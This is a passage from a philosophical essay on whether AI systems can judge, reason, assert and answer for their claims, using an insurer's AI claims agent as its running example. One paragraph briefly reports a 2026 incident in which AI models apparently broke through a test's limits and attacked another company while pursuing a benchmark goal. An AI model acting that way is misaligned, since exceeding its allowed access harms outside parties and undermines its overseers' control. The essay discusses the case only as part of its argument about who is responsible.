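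The mathematician knows that the sentence is true only if she knows that the machine is consistent, and she may have no way of finding that out if the machine is complicated. Otherwise she can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, the sentence is true, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that too. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, constructed a similar sentence about Lucas himself, to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true, but this does not mean that everyone else has a kind of insight that Lucas lacks.

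Lucas's argument also requires the machine to be consistent. A language model sometimes contradicts itself, as mathematicians do, so its answers cannot all be theorems of one consistent system.

Machines have meanwhile become good at finding proofs. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system built by Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language that allows a computer to check each step of a proof, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Proofs that a system writes in ordinary prose are unverified until mathematicians have checked them. Lucas could accept this, because he never claimed that machines prove nothing. But the checked proofs count against the idea that finding a new proof takes an insight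 no algorithm can match, even if they don't show whether the system understands what it has proved.

### Decisions and what fixes them

Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher (2024), in *Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism*, argue that a choice whose content was already settled is not a decision. In the bidt interview, Staudacher applies this to a spam filter, which decides nothing because programmers, or the training they arranged, have already fixed the criteria by which it sorts emails.

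He may well be right about spam filters, but human officials also apply criteria that other people fixed in advance. A driving examiner has to fail anyone who makes a serious error, but she still decides whether pulling out in front of a cyclist was one. The word "settled" is also ambiguous. The woman whose brother could predict that she would accept the job still had to make up her mind. A compatibilist would add that the decision is still hers if its earlier causes work through her own weighing of the reasons.

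If Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher insist that earlier causes must leave the result open, then whether human beings ever decide anything depends partly on physics. They reply that modern physics is not deterministic, but it is easy to give a machine an element of chance, and most chatbots already have one. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes a setting called temperature, which controls how often a language model outputs something other than the most probable next word. At zero, the model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. At higher settings its replies can vary, but nobody thinks that raising the temperature makes a chatbot start making decisions.

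Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would agree. They say that Agent Smith, a rogue program in *The Matrix*, is unpredictable only because of randomness and not because he weighs reasons. This is a good point, but it also applies to people. If a random event in the woman's brain tipped her towards taking the job, her choice would be less her own. Her choice is her own if she made it because of the reasons for it, and the absence of determinism does not ensure that.

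Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example supports the same conclusion. In one version, a neurosurgeon monitors a man's brain and will intervene if he is about to decide against her wishes. He decides as she wants without any help, so she does nothing. He seems responsible for his decision, although he could not have made a different one. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher reply that he had both options until he decided, and that he would not be responsible if she had interfered while he was still deliberating. They are right that such interference would remove his responsibility, but in Frankfurt's example she does not interfere, and the decision is the man's own because he reached it by deliberating.

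A machine whose every state followed from the one before could also meet that condition if it could deliberate. The argument therefore either casts doubt on human decisions as well or shows nothing specific to machines. In a footnote, Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher allow that AI systems of the distant future might have enough reason and freedom to be responsible, although such systems would have to be quite different from existing machines.

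### Judgment as more than calculation

Other philosophers say less about determinism and more about what judgment involves. In *Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT*, Zuber and Gogoll (2023) draw on Kant's argument that someone who applies a rule to a particular case has to judge that the case falls under it. If she needed another rule to judge this, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point she has to see that the rule fits, which people learn to do by practice. Zuber and Gogoll give the example of someone who knows that plagiarism is wrong but does not yet understand how this applies to text from a chatbot.

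Kant's argument was a serious problem for the AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose designers tried to write down an expert's knowledge as a long list of rules. It is less of a problem for language models, because training on examples is more like practice than like studying a rulebook. Zuber and Gogoll think a difference remains, because a language model calculates which words are probable, whereas people learn to judge by sharing a life with others, who show them at once when a remark is out of place. This may be true of today's models, but one could imagine a robot that grew up among people who corrected it.

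Nagl also draws on Kant, who noticed that instructions for curing a patient and instructions for poisoning him can be equally good as instructions. Kant called such instructions imperatives of skill. They specify how to reach an end, but not whether the end is good. Nagl thinks that algorithms can only carry out imperatives of this kind, so people always have to assess the ends. This is convincing for a program with one fixed goal. If an insurer's program simply minimises what the company pays out, more computing power will not make it consider whether that is fair to the claimants. A language model, however, can produce a detailed criticism of the insurer's goal when asked. This brings back the original question of whether the model is assessing the goal or only producing text like that of people who assess goals.

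Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, draws the contrast differently in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do so well "reckoning", which means manipulating representations. Judgment, he argues, also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. A courier's navigation program might direct her along a road that a flood has washed away. She sees the water and concludes that the map is wrong, because she has to drive on the actual road. Someone may correct the program, but that only gives it a new map. Cantwell Smith thinks a system capable of judgment would have to distinguish its representations from the things they represent, and care about getting those things right.

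Engineers seem able to meet the first of these requirements, since an AI agent that writes software can run its code, register that it fails and rewrite it. Making a program care about the truth is harder. A designer can give accuracy a high score, but nothing bad happens to the program if it is wrong, whereas the courier may drown. Perhaps only a being with something to lose can care about the truth, or perhaps the right organisation would be enough. Cantwell Smith argued that neither the older rule-based programs nor the newer learning ones judged, and that the methods for building them were not leading in that direction. He did not claim to have shown that no artefact could ever judge. He was writing three years before ChatGPT appeared, but a better text predictor would not by itself answer his argument.

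The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl makes a more radical claim in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018). He holds that to judge is to be conscious of judging. When a woman judges that it is raining, her awareness of judging is part of the judgment itself, not a later observation of it. That would explain why she can say whether she thinks it is raining without looking for evidence about herself. Her blood pressure, by contrast, rises and falls without her awareness, and she needs an instrument to measure it. If all of a machine's states are like blood pressure, then on Rödl's view it never judges anything.

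One might doubt that all human judgments are like this. A man who drives home while arguing with his passenger repeatedly judges the distance to the car in front, and afterwards remembers none of it. Rödl could reply that the man was aware of judging but paid it no attention. The thesis is harder to apply to machines, because it describes judgment from the judge's own point of view and offers no way to tell from outside who has one. A chatbot may produce the sentence "I judge that this was a slow leak", but it would probably do so whether or not it was conscious, because its training texts contain many sentences like that. Someone who believes that no machine is conscious can infer from Rödl's thesis that no machine judges, but she still needs a reason for her belief about consciousness.

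### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Suppose the claimant sees water on her kitchen floor and thinks a pipe has burst. If the water merely reminded her of burst pipes, she did not infer anything. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Boghossian connects this "taking" with responsibility. Taking is something a person does, so others can hold her responsible for reasoning badly.

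If Boghossian is right, reasoning and answerability are more closely connected than Darwall's naïve practical reasoner suggests. But Boghossian's condition is hard to spell out. If taking is a further belief, such as the belief that water on the floor supports the conclusion about the pipe, the claimant would seem to need another inference to get from this belief and the water to her conclusion. That inference would need another belief, and so on. Lewis Carroll presented a similar regress in a humorous 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, but this leaves it unclear what taking is.

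Gottlieb and colleagues also describe accounts of inference with weaker requirements. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a mind makes a simple inference when a built-in rule moves it from one thought to another because of how those thoughts are structured. The thinker need not be aware of the rule. Cameron Buckner thinks that even lions infer. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes only when the giraffes are stuck in a sandy riverbed and cannot kick. A lioness that recognises such a chance has made an inference in Buckner's sense, and a bad one if the sand turns out to be too shallow.

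Philosophers now disagree about whether language models infer anything. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are mostly rational and ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be. Any premises it had would be about patterns of words, and such premises do not support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that irrational thinkers are still thinkers. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

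They nevertheless suspect that language models, if they think at all, only associate one thing with another. Their evidence is how people change a model's behavior. If a woman gets sick after eating a certain kind of fish, its smell may still make her feel ill after she learns that someone had poisoned her meal, because reasons don't remove the association. It fades if she smells the fish many times without getting sick, or if something pleasant repeatedly accompanies the smell. Gottlieb and colleagues think that training changes language models in the same two ways. More text weakens the link between words that seldom occur together in it, and low scores from human raters discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question".

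This is not decisive, because rewards can also teach someone to reason. A boy who gets a gold star for each correct long division may learn a method he can apply to any numbers. One would have to look at what the training produced as well as how it worked.

Conversation is the obvious counterexample, since a chatbot can change its answer when a user gives it a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so they conclude that the user's message cannot become a belief, and that what the model does not believe cannot be its reason. But a woman whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories can hear that the 10:15 train isn't running and work out that she needs the 10:45, even though she will forget both trains within minutes. She reasons from something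 she holds in mind only briefly, and a model's temporary record of a conversation might play the same role.

Gottlieb and colleagues concede that conversations with language models do not always look like association. A model that receives the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 can supply 9 as the partner of 4, apparently by picking up a rule. Gottlieb and colleagues could still point out that a task may require inference without the whole system making one. When people see a chair, parts of their brains make inferences, but the people themselves do not reason that a chair is there. Whether language models infer is therefore partly an empirical question. The answer may also depend on the account of inference, since a model could satisfy Buckner's account but not Boghossian's.

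### A judge who gives the right verdict for no reason

Boghossian's condition concerns the basis of a conclusion as well as its truth, and the basis of a court's verdict matters a great deal. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines two judges who always produce, word for word, what a human judge would have written. One is a Martian who calculates from the positions of particles which ink marks the human judge would have left on the paper. The other is a "syntax monster" who predicts the same document from patterns in other texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only mention particles, and the monster patterns. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave "with a chuckle", because neither answer is even an attempt to justify the order.

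This problem would not arise if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the markets, because the economist relies on correlations too. But a court owes the parties a decision made for good reasons. Suppose one magistrate refuses bail because the defendant has fled twice before. Another refuses it in a similar case because the defendant reminds him of his brother-in-law, then copies the first magistrate's reasons into his judgment. The second magistrate has wronged the defendant, even if that defendant has also fled twice and the written judgment is flawless.

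This counts against the view of the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept AI judges once they could write sufficiently persuasive arguments for their decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that the decisions would not be based on those arguments. The claimant could make the same complaint about the insurer's agent. The reason it gives, that stains like hers take weeks to form, may be an excellent one for refusing her claim and still have had nothing to do with the refusal.

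Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires little of a judge. Even one who mechanically applies a foolish rule would satisfy him, because "there is a rule" is at least the kind of thing that could justify a verdict. His argument also doesn't depend on the Chinese Room, and he is willing to grant that an AI judge might understand every word of its judgments. He admits that juries are a difficulty for his argument, since they deliberate in secret and give no reasons, though each juror may have had a reason.

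His argument depends on the claim that every AI system of the relevant kind reaches its results by correlation, so an AI judge could only predict what people would regard as correct. This claim is hasty. The Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself. Its designers rewarded it for winning, and it made some moves that human experts would not have made.

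Ebrahimi Afrouzi also considers the objection that human judges are only neurons at work. He replies that this confuses two levels, because neurons correspond to a computer's circuits and reasoning takes place at a higher level. But a defender of AI judges can similarly say that correlations may explain how training shaped a network, while the finished network applies a rule. Researchers would have to examine a particular network to find out whether it applies the rule or only matches the verdicts the rule would give. Until they do, Tom has good grounds for objecting to it as his judge.

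### Any machine, or only some designs

If they worked, Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem and the argument about decisions would apply even to machines that nobody has built yet. Lucas's argument would rule out every machine that follows an algorithm, but it relies on a knowledge of consistency that people may not have. The argument about decisions would rule out every deterministic machine, and human beings too if their brains are deterministic. Searle's arguments apply only to things that are supposed to understand just because they run a program, and the systems reply casts doubt on the arguments even in those cases.

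Rödl says that anything that judges must be conscious of judging, and Boghossian says that anything that reasons must take its premises to support its conclusion. Neither condition excludes machines unless someone also shows that no machine could meet it.

The remaining arguments depend on how a system is designed. Kant's regress is a problem for programs made of written rules, and Nagl's objection is strongest against programs with a single fixed goal. Cantwell Smith criticizes the kinds of system that people had built by 2019. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss current language models, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi restricts himself to systems that work by finding correlations in data. These arguments give the claimant good reason to doubt that the insurer's agent judged her claim, but an engineer could answer them by building a different kind of system.

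## The claim that machines cannot commit themselves to what they say

Some philosophers argue that a machine can never commit itself to what it says, however well it reasons. If the insurer had sent a human surveyor, the claimant could hold him to his report, and he would have to defend it or take it back. Even if an engineer built a system that judged, it might still be like Darwall's naïve practical reasoner, who understands reasons but owes nobody an account of what he does.

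### Keeping score

According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), the American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that a speaker who asserts something commits himself to the claim and to defending it with reasons. A plumber who says that a pipe is pure copper also commits himself to its conducting electricity, even if he hasn't thought about electricity, and he cannot consistently add that the pipe is aluminium. Whether he has an entitlement to his claim, meaning the right to make it, depends on his grounds. If he only guessed, he is still committed to the claim but not entitled to make it.

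People in a conversation keep track of these commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. They keep track of actions as well as further claims. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and says that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the sentence without understanding what it commits a speaker to, so nobody needs to take it as a report.

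The insurer's agent justified the refusal by saying that the damage came from a slow leak, because stains like these take weeks to form. If a surveyor had written this, he would also have committed himself to the unstated claims that water had been reaching the floor for weeks, that the floor had been there that long, and that another customer with the same stains and policy should be refused too. To be entitled to say this, he would need photographs clear enough to tell a stain from a shadow, and some knowledge of how fast that kind of floor discolours.

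The claimant's fresh break does not contradict the surveyor, since a pipe can leak for a month and then burst. But he now has to explain the break and give her some evidence of the earlier leak. Suppose she then finds an invoice showing that a carpenter laid the floor nine days before the damage. The stains cannot be weeks old, so the surveyor has to withdraw his reason. He may look for a better one, but he can't let the refusal stand without a reason.

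An AI agent can do much of this. It can list what follows from its statement, compare the invoice with the photographs, and produce the words "I withdraw that". But staying bound by what it said is harder. Unless the program saves a note, tomorrow's conversation will start with no record of today's. The insurer might also replace the model overnight, and the refusal would remain in force because it is the insurer's.

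| What the challenge calls for | What the agent might do | What remains for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the reason | Cite the photographs and typical staining times | Show that the system is reliable with photographs like these |
| Withdrawal of the reason | Correct the claim record, if it has access | Make sure that no other letter or department relies on the old reason |
| Withdrawal of the refusal | Reopen the claim, if the insurer has given it that power | Decide how much power to give it, and overrule it when necessary |
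| Repair | Draft an apology and start a payment | Pay with its own money, and answer to the ombudsman |

An engineer could remove some of these limits by giving the agent a permanent record and more authority. Brandom adds a social condition that engineering alone would not meet. I may think I am a good chess player, but I count as one only if people whose chess I respect agree. Similarly, a speaker has authority to make claims only among people who can challenge her and whose right to do so she accepts. For Brandom, being committed is partly a matter of how people treat one another, so examining only the inside of a machine would not show whether it is committed.

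### Parrots, tigers and testimony

Brandom also describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a measuring instrument. But she can't treat the parrot as having told her so, because it has no idea what else follows from something being red. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like these squawks, and become testimony only when a human being vouches for them. For example, a hospital physicist who has checked a scanning program for a year may tell the doctors they can rely on it. If the program then misses a tumour, "the machine said so" may help to excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she told them.

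The comparison underrates chatbots, which can state many of the consequences of calling something red. Sparrow and Flenady reply that these connections do not extend to action, because ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light. But a driverless car can, and an engineer could connect a language model to one. Sparrow and Flenady could still say that nobody can hold the car responsible if it fails to stop.

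In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), the computational linguist David Schlangen distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning program conforms if it outputs "There is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. A participant can also defend her choice of word or correct someone else's, for instance by pointing out that leopards have spots and tigers have stripes. Children learn to talk partly through such corrections. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of infants' early attempts at speech led to some repair of a mistake or misunderstanding.

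The language model that Schlangen tried in 2022 could not accept pictures. When asked which of two objects was green, it repeated a sentence about green being refreshing. Today's chatbots accept photographs and can explain how a leopard's coat differs from a tiger's, so they at least appear to participate. Schlangen also says that an organisation must take over the commitments of any system it deploys, because the system cannot "suffer the consequences". This second point does not depend on what the system can do.

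Sparrow and Flenady's main argument is that asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible, that machines cannot be responsible, and that machines therefore cannot assert. They say that this works for anyone who accepts the second premise, whatever the reason. But as they largely acknowledge, it gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to accept it. She could instead reason that because chatbots seem to assert things, they might be responsible. So a defender of the presupposition argument cannot use the conclusion that machines don't assert as evidence for claim (c), that machines lack reason and answerability.

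### Who speaks when a chatbot answers

In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn look at what happens to speakers who get things wrong. In a passage Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they consider what sanctions for asserting might require. Hearers would have to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker would have to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility would have to be bad for the speaker. On this test, Google's model LaMDA and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow are not good candidates for making assertions. People can lower their trust in such systems and developers can adjust them, but Butlin and Viebahn say the systems have no interests, so nothing is bad for them.

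Other philosophers reject holding machines to their words at all. Philip Nickel called it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion, and thought that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a text-generating system as a proxy that performs speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed it. A future system that acquired interests might pass Butlin and Viebahn's test, but if Nickel is right, no improvement in a machine would make it accountable for what it says.

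Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. Someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks has a complaint against Amazon, not Alexa. The insurer's agent seems to be in the same position, since both its refusal and the reasons it gives are the insurer's.

But Löhr thinks the view fails for an assistant that goes on learning in its owner's home. He imagines an Alexa 2.0 whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year. Its owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon never said the oven would be on, and its technician finds nothing wrong with the device. The broken commitment was made to the owner in particular, so someone seems to owe him an apology, but nobody is available to give one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

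He thinks it creates a dilemma. People must either broaden their notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave people with no language for what chatbots do. He finds the first option more attractive.

The second option is easier to accept than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock tells the time and that a road sign says the bridge is closed, without expecting either object to answer for a mistake. Löhr mentions the proposal that conversations with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. He also concedes in a footnote that an utterance might count as a promise without the usual consequences for who owes what. If so, one could describe Alexa as promising without implying that anyone is bound by the promise.

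Amazon also probably owes the owner something. A company that sells a device knowing it will sometimes fail to turn on the oven can explain why it thought the device was ready to sell, even if it could not foresee this particular failure. Baum and colleagues' view of answerability would require at least that explanation. Broadening the notion of responsibility, by contrast, would let the owner blame Alexa without making Alexa any more able to make amends.

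### Chatbots in discourse ethics

Habermas's theory requires more of speakers. He did not apply it to chatbots in any detail, but the Italian philosopher Paolo Monti has done so twice. In *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) argued that language models can be authors, because they produce original contributions that may help people understand one another. But he argued that they are not full communicative agents, so human beings have to act as their moral proxies. In his view, someone who brings a chatbot's text into a public debate should say where it came from and be ready to defend its claims. Owners, developers, users and people who share the text all have some responsibility for it, though none of them has quite the responsibility of someone who wrote it herself.

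In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) partly revised this account. He now calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform impressively in conversation but lack communicative competence and agency. One of his arguments concerns the three validity claims. A speaker can back a claim to truth through her dealings with the physical world, a claim to rightness through her relations with other people, and a claim to sincerity through the fit between her actions and her inner states. Monti holds that a chatbot has none of these relations, so it can only recombine claims that people made in its training texts.

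This argument is less convincing about truth than about the other two. A historian of ancient Rome also gets nearly everything she knows from texts, and she can still defend it. The insurer's agent receives photographs of the floor as well as text. The problem with sincerity has partly changed since 2024, when Monti could say that language models had no actions to show beyond their writing. An agent that says it has reopened a claim may or may not have done so, and the claimant can check. Checking would show whether the agent did what it said, but not whether it had any inner state for its words to express.

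Monti also argues that a communicative agent can question the norms she follows and change course in response to reasons. A chatbot adapts to its users, but its developers impose its guidelines. If they ban a word, he says, it can neither use the word nor contest the ban. This example doesn't show much. A newspaper editor may delete a word from every article a reporter writes, and the reporter may still have good objections to the rule. A chatbot can likewise criticize a filter that it has no power to remove. One would need to know whether the criticism influences what the system does when it has the power to act on it.

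Monti limits his conclusion to current systems. He thinks chatbots could come closer to reciprocity if they showed which sources a statement was based on, instead of producing another text that merely looks like an explanation. That would help the claimant by giving her something to check, even if the agent never became her partner in Habermas's sense.

### A position that others confer

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio makes a broader claim, which he says no improvement in machines' abilities could overturn. He argues that three conditions hold whenever people converse with a language model: only people enforce the standards of correctness, only people bear the commitments, and an output has no standing until a person takes it up. The last condition hardly distinguishes machines from people, since a surveyor's letter also has no effect if nobody opens it. The dispute is about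 who can bear commitments.

Fenoglio argues that bearing a commitment is a position, not a capability, so no test of a system's behaviour could show that it had one. This is partly right. A spectator at a tennis match may see the ball better than the umpire, but she can't call it out because nobody has appointed her. The players could appoint her, however. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines a position of this kind, so his argument does not support step 7 of the presupposition argument, the conclusion about every possible machine. Ability also matters more than he allows, because it would be pointless to appoint an umpire who couldn't see.

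He applies his view to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke through the limits of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a benchmark goal. He says people must answer for the result because people set the goal and granted the permissions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could owe an answer too, since Baum and colleagues hold that several parties may each owe a full answer.

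### Keshet's argument from commitment

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, puts the case against current systems in the form of numbered premises. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can take on commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
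3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems, the kind of neural network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity, so they lack free will.
5. So transformer-based systems are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. When a woman looks into the yard and thinks there is a dog there, her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if the animal is really a fox. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic because the thought means something to her whether or not anyone interprets it. A thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived, and a wrong reading makes the thermometer faulty rather than mistaken.

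The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4 without any mention of free will. Premise 3 mainly shows that Keshet does not assume free actions must be unpredictable. He thinks they must be responsive to reasons and belong to the agent, which a compatibilist can accept.

Keshet answers four objections. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them is a good way to predict it. Keshet replies that this predictive usefulness doesn't make the system's states meaningful to it. A functionalist may say that the right causal organisation is enough, and he replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't establish that a system owns what it says. He tells the compatibilist that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern these systems. The last objection is that chatbots produce good moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may defend keeping promises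 in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two.

Researchers can test the claim in the last answer, which may be truer of some models than of others. The answer to functionalism misdescribes the view, because functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. The answer to compatibilism assumes that a process cannot be both statistical and responsive to reasons. A physiologist could describe the claimant's neurons statistically, and the claimant would still have changed her mind because of the plumber's report.

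### What sampling does

Keshet is right that picking a word at random is not choosing it. Suppose the agent has processed the claim, and the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.6, "burst" 0.3 and "hidden" 0.1 as the next word after "The damage came from a". If the program always takes the most probable word, it will write "slow" every time. If it samples from all three, it will write "burst" about three times in ten. If it uses top-k sampling with k set to 2, it will drop "hidden" and write "slow" about two times in three. If a claimant's payment depended on the sampled word, the outcome would be a matter of luck.

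Keshet goes further and says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining, which raises log *p*(next word | earlier words) for human texts and always gives the model the real preceding words rather than its own guesses. It is false of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate answers, normally by sampling, before anyone can score them. Reinforcement learning raises the expected score E[*R*(*y*)], where *y* is an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities.

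The error matters because Keshet reasons from how models are trained to what they can have learned. He says the training objective contains only statistical regularities of language and nothing about truth. But a score that depends on whether a program runs, or whether a sum is correct, depends on more than how people usually write. This weakens his case for premise 4, but it doesn't show that the system chooses, just as natural selection working on random mutations doesn't show that an organism chose its mutations.

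### Whether intrinsic intentionality assumes the conclusion

Keshet says he is neutral about what intrinsic intentionality is, and that physical processes might produce it. So there should be a difference between a brain and a transformer that explains why one has it and the other doesn't. He offers Searle's argument about symbols and a related one by Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get their meaning if a system only connects them with other symbols. For systems that also process images, Keshet cites studies suggesting that they often neglect the image and rely on text. This is a reason to doubt those systems, but better engineering could remove it.

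Keshet also says there is no evidence that the states of these systems mean anything to them. A defender of the systems could reply that there is no evidence against it either, because the definition doesn't explain how an observer could recognise a state that is meaningful to its owner. People usually recognise such states in one another by talking and acting together, but Keshet rules out talk as evidence in the case of machines. He may be right to distrust it, since models learn from human talk. But then whether people find premise 4 obvious or absurd will depend on what they already believed about machines.

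According to Keshet, to have the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own is to recognise them as expressions of one's commitments and to be answerable for them. If being answerable is part of this capacity, then saying that a machine lacks the capacity is partly saying that it isn't answerable. The argument is valid, but someone who doubted the conclusion would have the same doubt about premise 4. Keshet could avoid this problem by describing the capacity differently, for example as keeping track of what one has said and revising it when it conflicts with something else. One would then have to test whether particular systems have it.

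### Moral authority, remorse and the body

Robert Sparrow tries to explain what even a machine that tracked its commitments perfectly would lack. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go on treating his unconscious father. If they stop, the father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on the work of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although it would be sensible to use an app to work out mortgage repayments. Anyone can do Adam's arithmetic for him, but the decision about his father remains his, and any remorse he feels will be about what he decided.

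Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow holds that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. Advice from a widow who once had to make the same decision about her husband may be worth hearing for Adam, though the same words would be banal on a tea towel. She can commit herself to her words because of the life she has led, and her face and voice show how seriously she means them. Sparrow argues that machines have neither such a life nor such a face, so they cannot be wise or foolish.

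This is a good reason for Adam not to leave the decision to an app, but a person can be answerable for advice without having moral authority. A nineteen-year-old who has never lost anyone may have nothing useful to tell Adam, but she still has to answer for any reckless advice she gives him. The claimant also doesn't need wisdom from the insurer's agent about how quickly a wooden floor stains, which is the kind of question Sparrow regards as impersonal.

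His argument about remorse bears more directly on responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady hold that someone can be responsible only if it makes sense to suppose that he feels remorse, that others punish him, and that they might feel remorse for blaming him unjustly. People rely partly on a person's expression and tone of voice to tell remorse from annoyance at being caught. If someone claimed that a machine resembling a filing cabinet was sorry, nobody would know what to look for. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that the distinction between real and apparent remorse does not apply to such a machine.

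But a woman with total paralysis may be able to communicate only by moving her eyes across a keyboard, and what she writes and does next can still convince her friends that she is sorry. Sparrow could reply that people would never have had the idea of remorse without expressive faces, and that they extend it to her because she is human. That may well be so, but it concerns how people acquired the idea, and they might extend it beyond human beings. They already blame insurance companies, which have no faces, although one could say that they are really blaming the people who work there.

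Sparrow considers a machine with an expressive body that lived alongside people and established itself among them. He suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine. If that is his answer, the claim that no machine can be moral depends partly on how we use the word "machine", and an engineer can learn little from it about what she could build.

### Answering with nothing to lose

Schlangen, Butlin and Viebahn, and Sparrow all connect responsibility with the possibility that things go badly for the speaker. They are clearly right about punishment. A fine can hurt a company and prison can hurt a person, but deleting a program that has no interests removes it without punishing it.

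It is less clear that answering for a claim requires having something to lose. Suppose the surveyor who blamed a slow leak is in hospital, with a few days to live and no family. The claimant brings him her invoice, and he admits that he was wrong and rings the insurer to say so. He has no career left to protect, and losing credibility can hardly harm him. Yet she was right to ask him, and he has given her what she asked for. He would also have been answerable if he had refused to look at the invoice.

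Someone might object that the surveyor learned to answer for his reports because he had things to lose all his life. Most people probably do learn that way, but a condition for learning something need not be a condition for continuing to do it. The objection would be stronger if it were about what the surveyor still cares about, which is being right about the leak and having treated the claimant fairly. A man who cared about neither might say the same words to the claimant just to make her go away, and it would be odd to call that defending his report.

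So answering may require caring whether one's reasons are good, even if it doesn't require fearing what will happen if they aren't. Cantwell Smith asked for something like this when he said that judgment needs a commitment to the world. In humans the two kinds of concern develop together, so it is hard to tell whether a system with no welfare of its own could care about its reasons without fearing the consequences. Butlin and Viebahn's condition would exclude such a system from making assertions, but if applied to each speaker separately, it would also exclude the dying surveyor. They could apply it to kinds of speaker instead, and include him because losing credibility is normally bad for people. But then they would need to explain why what is normal for people should decide whether he, or anything else, can answer now.

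## The reply that the right functional organisation is enough

A functionalist would say that a surveyor cares whether his reasons are good if he checks them, gives them up when they fail, and is easier to persuade than to bribe. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role in a system, just as a doorstop is whatever keeps a door open, whether a rubber wedge or a brick. For example, water on the floor tends to produce the belief that a pipe has burst, and that belief tends to make anyone who wants a dry floor turn off the water. If a machine has a state with those causes and effects, it has the belief, unless Searle's Chinese Room argument against functionalism succeeds.

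Functionalists can accept the first five steps of the presupposition argument, including the step that only a being with reason and answerability can be a responsible agent. They reject claim (c), that machines lack these capacities, if it is meant to cover every possible machine. But they disagree about which functional organisation is enough, and some of their best-known definitions are not about answerability.

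### Predicting a machine by its reasons

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett began with how people predict behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour people can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really has beliefs and desires, and he allowed that even a thermostat has a few very simple ones.

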